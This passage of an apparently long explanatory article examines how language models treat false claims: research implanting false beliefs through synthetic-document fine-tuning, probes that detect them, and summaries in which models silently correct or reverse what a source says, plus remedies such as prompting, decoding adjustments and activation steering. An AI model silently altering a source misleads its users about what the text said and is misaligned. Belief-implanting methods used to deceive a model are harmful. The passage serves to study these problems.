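- Synthetic-document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

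The researchers then set tasks that depended on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false temperature in these tasks, but the directly edited model generally didn't. Changing one link in the weights could change the answer to a question without changing much else.

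The researchers also challenged the other two models, the prompted one and the fine-tuned one. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the fine-tuned one usually kept it. More reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen model's reasoning identified 350°F as the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

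An article that someone pastes in for a summary is more like the system prompt than the training documents. The model can draw conclusions from the article's claims and drop them when challenged, roughly as a careful reader would with a doubtful source.

Fine-tuning worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

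Evidence from the model's activations was also mixed. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from fine-tuning or from a prompt, even though the model abandoned the prompted ones when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then built probes to detect implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B. These detected most of them, but missed three of the five about events before the end of the model's training data and all of those about later events. The misses on later events are unsurprising, since the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The synthetic documents also used words for surprise unusually often, and the researchers suspect that their probes partly detected this instead of falsehood.

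As a comparison for their own method, Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of fine-tuning on Qwen3 8B, training a separate model for each of 25 false facts. When challenged, these models kept to their false facts better than the single model that was given its facts in the prompt. They also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Training a model on a false fact apparently affected more of what it had learned than that one fact.

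### Training documents labelled as false

Putting a warning on a document has surprisingly little effect on what a model learns from training on it. Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it recognised them as false, which shows that it could understand the warnings.

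The researchers leave open whether the model failed to apply the warning during training or learned the claims in spite of it. Either is plausible, since training makes every word of a document more likely. In a document of about 500 tokens, nearly all the text after the warning is written as if the claim were true.

A different instruction did prevent the learning. The researchers trained the model on chats in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer treated the facts as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, not how it answers as itself. The system prompt also stated the false facts, so the model may have had less to learn because it could copy them from the context. However, training on documents that began with a summary of the false facts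 still implanted the plausible ones, so copying is probably not the full explanation.

These documents rejected the claim once and then supported it at length, much like a false article with a correction at the top. A fact-check argues against the claim throughout, so these documents don't show that fact-checks in the training data teach the myths they debunk.

### What is so and what someone believes

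In simple cases, models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". In a harder version, the model has to infer the belief from who saw whom paint the cup. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed this version or relied on the order of the sentences, while three of about 7 billion solved it.

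To find where the separation happens, Steele and colleagues copied a small part of the activations from one example into another. When they copied the right part from an example whose answer was "red" into one whose answer was "blue", the model answered "red". They located this part using questions about beliefs, but copying it changed answers about reality 89–95% as effectively as answers about beliefs. It therefore holds the colour without recording whether the colour is a belief or a fact. A different part, at the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. Copying that part switched the model's answer between Anna's belief and reality without bringing over the other example's colour.

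This might help explain how attributions disappear from summaries. If the network stores "1923" without marking that it came from the mayor, whether the attribution appears depends on what happens when the model writes the sentence. This is a guess, because the experiments used short templates, mostly about colours, and did not include summaries.

Models are worse at acknowledging a false belief when it belongs to the user than when it belongs to someone else. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. One type had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when X was true and 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models were right 95% of the time when the false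 belief belonged to a third person and 62.6% of the time when it belonged to the user.

That difference suggests that the models could represent a false belief but treated the user's as something to correct. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 family. They used 1,000 of the statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", average accuracy was still 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember", but the marking there is debatable because people normally say "remember" only of things that happened, so someone who "remembers" a falsehood arguably doesn't remember it. The gap was 49 points for "am certain", which doesn't have this problem.

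A model judge sorted a sample of the models' reasoning by whether it checked if the statement was true. The models answered correctly on 25.1% of the false beliefs when their reasoning made this check, and on 75.8% when it didn't. The researchers then changed the instructions. The figures are average accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | Standard prompt | Told to check facts | Allowed to check | Told not to check |
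|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but misread it, answering whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. The last column supports this. The third column shows that the explanation is incomplete, because merely allowing models to check facts also raised accuracy. Perhaps any mention of fact-checking made the question clearer. The researchers also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% but did little for the other models.

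This resembles silent correction because the model judges a claim it was asked to report. The reporting verb can also imply a judgement. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that both people and 41 language models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to a character when the text used "thinks". A summary that changes "the mayor said the bridge opened in 1923" to "the mayor thinks the bridge opened in 1923" keeps the attribution but may suggest that the mayor is wrong.

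### Philosophical accounts

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, which Steele and colleagues list as accuracy (roughly, being right about most things the model could have learned), coherence (fitting with the model's other beliefs), uniformity (working the same way across subjects) and use (affecting what the model does). The truth signal meets the accuracy condition well for plainly worded statements. It meets the coherence condition less consistently, as the model with two views of gravity shows. On uniformity, Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of truth usually worked on others, but Haller and colleagues found that unusual wording damaged the signal much more for some subjects, such as world history, than for others, such as sociology.

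The use condition has the least support. Marks and Tegmark could change a model's verdicts by moving its activations along a truth direction, but Ying and colleagues made answers slightly worse by moving activations along the most general truth direction. Each condition is a matter of degree, so a model might meet them for one fact but not for another.

Knowledge usually requires more than belief, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues reviewed the main definitions, adapted them to language models, and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which they preferred and whether models can know things. If knowledge is true belief that is consistent with what follows from it, the tests of paraphrase and inference cover most of what it requires. But a model that passes them could still lack knowledge if justification is also required.

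Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, says a belief can be justified because it came from a reliable process or because the person who holds it understands the reasons for it. Hila argues that language models have only something like the first kind of justification, since they pass on information whose basis other people established. On this view, a model that changes 1923 to 1932 usually passes on information reliably, but it hasn't examined the evidence for either date. The experiments above show that this reliability depends on conditions, since a model that recalls a fact in one direction can miss it in the other.

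Shanahan, who gave the earlier example of Neil Armstrong and Frodo, later argued with McDonell and Reynolds that a chat assistant is best understood as playing a character. The experiment with pretending fits this view well, because what the model learned while playing a part didn't carry over to its ordinary answers. So does Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the truth signal can reverse when a conversation changes the assistant's role. But a network still needs facts to play a well-informed assistant convincingly. It has to produce 1932 and not 1923, even when the question is worded in a way nobody has used before.

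In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reject any description of language models as having beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph in which each word leads to others with learned probabilities. They argue that such a system tracks which words go together, not what is true. In their view, nothing inside it distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, and making the model larger only makes it more fluent. They use the term "Epistemia" for the feeling of knowing something without having judged it, which people get when they accept a model's plausible text instead of evaluating the evidence.

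The description of the output is fair, but it doesn't explain what goes into computing the probabilities. Researchers can test the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes true from false, and both the truth probes and the signs of falsity in the unmodified Qwen model's activations are evidence against it. Scale also improves more than fluency, at least in Steele and colleagues' tests, where only the larger models tracked what a character could have seen.

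Other results support the sceptics. The truth signal depends more on wording than one would expect if the model had a firm grasp of the fact. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Haller and colleagues tested, was the most fragile by one of their measures. The warning about readers holds whatever happens inside the network, because a fluent summary can make people feel they have weighed a source they never saw.

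### Patterns that follow the fact

A language model can both know a fact and have learned it as a pattern, since everything it learns from text is a pattern of some kind. The useful distinction is between patterns that depend on particular wording and patterns that depend on the fact itself. A model that can produce "1932" only after "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" has the first kind. If it can also work out the bridge's age, spot the error in an article that gives 1923, and return to 1932 after accepting a user's wrong date, it has the second kind, and it is reasonable to say that it knows the date in a practical sense. This doesn't settle whether it has reasons for the date or any experience of believing it.

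Real cases lie between the two. In a large current model, the date of a famous bridge probably passes most of the tests, while the model may recall a minor politician's birthplace in only one direction, such as from the name to the place. A model can silently correct a date using only the first kind of pattern, because a strong tendency to write "1932" after certain words is enough to displace the article's date. To add a note that the article is wrong, the model must also connect the two dates and keep track of which one the article gives and which one is correct.

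## What should a model do with a claim it rejects, and what makes it do so?

A model that recognises the wrong year in the bridge article can keep 1923, keep it and add a separate note, correct it openly within the text, change it to 1932 without telling anyone, or decline the task. The right choice depends mainly on what the reader will do with the output, and on whether the rewrite reports someone else's claims or states the user's own.

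### Four kinds of work

A clinical record is a clear case where a model should keep a claim it rejects. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that antibiotics cured their flu last winter. Antibiotics don't act on flu viruses, so a model might change this to "antibiotics cured a bacterial infection last winter". That would give the patient a diagnosis nobody made and hide from the next doctor that the patient expects antibiotics for flu. The model can add a note about the error, provided the doctor can tell the note apart from what the patient said.

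In legal evidence, an error may be the most important thing in the document. A witness who gives a wrong date may have a poor memory or may be lying, and a summary that corrects the date removes the reason to ask which. Li and colleagues argue that people in law, medicine and science need the inaccuracies in original documents to analyse them properly. A note about the error is riskier here than in a medical record because the court may have to decide whether the witness was wrong, so the note belongs in a separate memo to the lawyer.

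A news digest is a harder case. Its readers want to know what happened, and most won't open the article, so a faithful digest spreads the article's mistakes. That is a good reason to add a note or correct the mistakes openly, but not to correct them silently, because a model's memory is most likely to be out of date on news. Suppose an article and a model disagree about 100 recent facts and the article is right about 90 of them. Silent correction would fix 10 errors and introduce 90. If they disagreed about the opening year of a famous bridge, the model would more likely be right.

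Correction is easiest to justify in proofreading, because the user wants their own text to be accurate. A visible change is better than a silent one, because only the writer knows what they meant, and they can reject a change they see. "1923" could be a typing slip, but work on the Sydney Harbour Bridge began that year, so the writer may have the right year and the wrong verb. Silent correction still has a reasonable defence, since a mistyped date is like any other misspelling and nobody wants a note about every one.

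Declining to rewrite or summarise a text rarely helps. It is honest, but a moderator who needed a summary of a post about vaccines still has to read the post. Refusal makes more sense for a text that would do harm no matter who reports it, such as working instructions for a weapon, than for one that gets a date wrong.

Zahraei and colleagues argue for faithfulness only when the request is something like "summarize what this document claims", and say that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. The two kinds of request can overlap, because a person who asks for a summary of a page about a home remedy may be about to try it.

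When a user's question rests on a mistake, it is usually best for the model to correct it openly. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 30 to 60 percentage points of accuracy when questions contained false or contradictory statements. They score responses from 1 (accepts and reinforces the false claim) to 5 (identifies the error, refutes it and answers the question).

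A faithful summary of the bridge article would score badly on this scale but pass under FaithConflict's rules. A summary with an open correction in the text could get full marks on the scale and fail under those rules. Of the five options, only a faithful summary with a separate note could do well on both. The scale also has no level for silent correction, where the answer is right but the user never learns that the premise was wrong.

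### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the current version, dated October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. This means working out what people want, including in situations their instructions don't cover, which is different from being faithful to a source. A model asked to "tidy this up" might therefore need to keep a wrong date in a witness's account but flag one in the user's own essay.

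Another of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Silently correcting a claim breaks this rule, because the user doesn't find out what the model did to the text. Silently repeating an error that the model recognises arguably breaks it too, since this hides what the model knows. A note telling the user about the error and any correction avoids both problems. It also fits the value of human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

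The previous year's version had a more specific rule, in which OpenAI (2025) told models translating, annotating or reformatting a text not to change anything the user hadn't asked them to change. On a strict reading, this forbids both open and silent corrections within the text but allows a note. The 2026 update dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, so the rule probably still holds in substance. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An error in a news digest is a difficult case because the reader wants both the article's content and the truth.

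Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. The rules don't cover what Anthropic has called performative assertions. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character.

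A summary fits neither category neatly, because it makes a sincere claim about what the article says but not about the bridge. Repeating the false date is therefore not a lie, but silently changing it misstates what the article says. The constitution also says Claude should be open about declining part of a task, and should not hand over a weaker result while pretending otherwise. Silently reversing a claim in a summary is much like that pretence.

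Models don't always meet the aims in these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

### Telling the model to keep to the text

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the given text. Li and colleagues found that this instruction roughly halved silent corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With soft swaps, GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% to under 2.5%. The instruction doesn't mention errors, so it can help users who don't know that their source contains one. But the share of summaries that keep the source's altered name may rise by less than the share of corrections falls, because a summary can also leave the name out.

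Zahraei and colleagues tested a stricter instruction on 15 models. It told them to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of opposing documents that six of the models reported faithfully.

| Model | Standard prompt | With the instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
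| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

The median change across the 15 models was a gain of 8.8 points. The researchers write that the instruction made five models worse, but their figures show that four declined, one of them by only 0.3 points, and one did not change.

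Asking a model to be faithful can make it less faithful, as happened with Gemma 3 12B on documents containing stereotypes. Under the standard prompt, it often repeated the document's claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The faithfulness instruction banned both disclaimers and corrections. With that instruction, disclaimers on these documents fell to zero, and faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Dropping the disclaimers alone would not have lowered the score, because a plain report also counts as faithful, so in many cases the model must have started to hedge, correct or otherwise change the claim. The same instruction raised Gemma's faithfulness on health and scientific misinformation from 65.4% to 84.6%, so the effect depends on the topic as well as the model.

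Claude's improvement was also uneven. Its faithfulness on false mathematics rose from 64.3% to 91.3%, but on stereotypes it rose only from 25.2% to 39.7%. On plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, it was 73.1% with both prompts.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't resolve the conflict. As evidence, they quote GPT-4o's summary of a document claiming that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" the claim. But in the version of the test without a system prompt, the instruction reduced such reversals from 14.8% to 0.3% of GPT-4o's summaries of opposing safety documents. Prompting removed most of the problem for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on this test, though it isn't a general solution.

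A prompt that doesn't make a model faithful can still shift its failures from silent reversals to hedges, which a reader has some chance of noticing. For the version of Tulu 3 70B from before its last training stage, the instruction cut silent reversals of safety documents from 27.2% to 10.9%, while hedges rose from 8.8% to 27.2%.

An instruction like this works on bad sources as well as good ones. A model that follows it perfectly will report, without warning, that a study proved vaccines change human DNA, and the reader may believe it. A better instruction would ask for a faithful summary, followed by any doubts under a separate heading. The heading might also help keep the doubts from being lost if another model later shortens the summary. Zahraei and colleagues tested only the version that forbids doubts.

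### Adjusting the scores as the model writes

A developer who can see a model's scores for each possible next word can also change them. Shi and colleagues, who compared a word's probability with and without the source, turned that comparison into a method called context-aware decoding. The model processes the request twice for every word, once with the source and once without it, and combines the two scores:

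$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+a)\, s_{\text{with}} - a\, s_{\text{without}}$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $a = 0$ leaves the model as it was. A higher $a$ favours words that the source made more likely and penalises words that the model would have expected anyway. Suppose the summary of the bridge article has reached "opened in", with these invented scores and $a = 0.5$:

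| Next word | With the article | Without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| 1932 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.1 |

If "1932" and "1923" were the only two candidates, the adjustment would raise the probability of "1923" from 40% to 71%. Any $a$ above about 0.15 is enough to put "1923" ahead.

Shi and colleagues reported that the method improved LLaMA's summaries by 14.3% on automatic measures of agreement with the source. It needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation and requires scores that users of commercial assistants generally can't see or change.

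The formula also has no information about which date is right. It would help a model copy Argentina's third World Cup win from a correct document for the same reason that it helps to keep 1923. It might even interfere with an honest note, because after "the article gives 1923, but the bridge opened in", the model needs to write the year it learned in training, and the formula penalises that year.

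A fixed $a$ can change word choice even where there is no conflict. If an ordinary word scores 3.0 both with and without the article, its adjusted score is still 3.0. A word that scores 2.5 with the article and 1.0 without it rises to 3.25 and ranks above the ordinary word. The summary then needlessly uses more of the article's vocabulary.

*AdaCAD* (2024) refined the method by choosing a new $a$ for each word. It sets $a$ to the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so the probabilities barely change where the two runs agree. But the adjustment can be too weak where they disagree. For the two years in the table, the measure is about 0.14, just under the 0.15 needed, so on its own it would leave "1932" slightly ahead.

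Later methods, including *ParamMute* and one by Li, Chen and Tong, adjusted attention heads or feed-forward blocks rather than the final scores. These methods require access to the network, so a person using a commercial assistant has to rely on prompts instead.

### Training a model to report its sources

Training could make faithfulness the default, so that users wouldn't have to ask for it. The older experiments on question answering and summarising showed that models trained on altered texts learn to follow the text. To test this on a modern assistant, Zahraei and colleagues ran a new round of DPO on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing source and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one.

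After this training, the gap in faithfulness between confirming and opposing documents was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the version trained with Tulu 3's original DPO. Faithfulness on opposing documents was 86.7%, compared with 74.1%. Nearly all of the difference came from the safety group, where faithfulness was 85.0% after this training and 55.2% with the original DPO. Faithfulness to false facts and mathematics was about 82% to 83% in both versions. Training on faithful pairs therefore did little to reduce the kind of error in the bridge article.

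Even for safety documents, the new pairs may have helped less than they appear to have. Before any DPO, the fine-tuned model already reported 86.0% of the opposing safety documents faithfully under the same prompt, and after DPO on the new pairs it reported 85.0%. The new training may only have avoided the harm done by the original preference data, without teaching the model anything more about reporting. It used only 1,119 pairs, all of one kind, and apparently left out the rest of Tulu 3's preference data. A stronger test would add the faithful pairs to the full preference set and see whether the gap still shrinks.

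That test would also help to show what side effects the remedy has. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the retrained model's general ability or safety. It may have lost some of the useful behaviour that the original DPO taught, including refusals unrelated to summaries.

The larger worry is that a model trained to follow its sources may stop questioning them. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat false facts in the prompt as its own knowledge, the signs of falsity in its activations almost disappeared. Their training went much further than teaching a model to summarise faithfully, which doesn't require it to accept the source's claims. But preference pairs that always reward plain repetition could push a model in the same direction. If it stopped detecting errors, it couldn't add notes about them.

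Zahraei and colleagues call for training data that separate representing what a source says from responding to it, two duties that current training mixes up. For the bridge article, the chosen answer could be a summary that keeps 1923, followed by a note giving the correct date, 1932. The rejected answers could include a summary that silently changes the date and one that repeats it without comment. Pairs like these would reward the model for noticing the error and for reporting the article's claim unchanged.

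### Steering the activations

The last remedy changes the activations directly while the model reads and writes. Zahraei and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B both versions of 82 FaithConflict documents and subtracted the activations for the confirming version from those for the opposing one. At layer 30, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences. If $h$ is the activations and $u$ is a direction of length 1, researchers can remove the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, or add a chosen amount $c$ of $u$:

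$$\text{removal: } h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + c\,u$$

With two numbers instead of thousands, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. This erases everything the network had computed along the first number and doesn't change the second.

In 30 selected safety cases, removing the direction raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28. It fixed 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries and made one of the others unfaithful. The scoring is a weak point, because the researchers had meant to select only cases that Gemma had reported unfaithfully, yet their keyword search counted 18 of the 30 as faithful before they changed anything. When a model judge scored the experiment instead, removal fixed only 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries.

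Steering along a similar direction at layer 25 gave a clearer result, raising faithfulness from 76% to 93% of 100 cases, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, in a smaller test, the benefit grew with steering strength only up to a point, then collapsed at about twice the best strength.

The direction seems to concern how a text refers to its source. When Zahraei and colleagues converted it into words at a later layer, one end gave "according" and its translations in more than ten languages, and the other gave words such as "despite", "unfortunately" and "although". They therefore describe it as a contrast between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it, and avoid calling it a faithfulness direction.

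Distancing is sometimes the right response, so a model permanently steered towards reporting may pass on a dangerous home remedy without comment when a user asks for advice. A model would also use the same distancing words to begin an honest note. A developer could steer the model only while it writes the summary and stop before it writes the note, but the experiment didn't try this.

### Reporting first, then checking

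All of these remedies make a model follow its source more closely, so they also make it repeat the source's errors more reliably. The obvious way to reduce this problem is to have the model first write a summary without judging the claims. A second step then checks the source for errors and records any it finds in notes beside the summary, but cannot change the summary itself.

The method Wang and colleagues propose for questions with false premises could serve as the second step. It breaks the input into small claims, checks whether each is true and looks for pairs that contradict each other. One role then drafts a plan for correcting the errors, another looks for gaps and overcorrections in it, and a third settles any disagreement. Wang and colleagues use the result to correct the user in the answer itself, but for a rewrite the same findings could go into the notes. A judge with a checklist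 could then compare the summary with the source and look for missing hedges or attributions.

This takes more computation than a single summary, and the notes could be wrong, as LLaMA's would have been about Argentina's World Cup wins. Too many false alarms would also teach people to ignore the notes. It would help if each note gave the source's version, the model's version and the date when the model's training data ended. A reader could then see that the article about Argentina was newer than the model, and that newer information was unlikely to explain the disagreement about the bridge's opening year.
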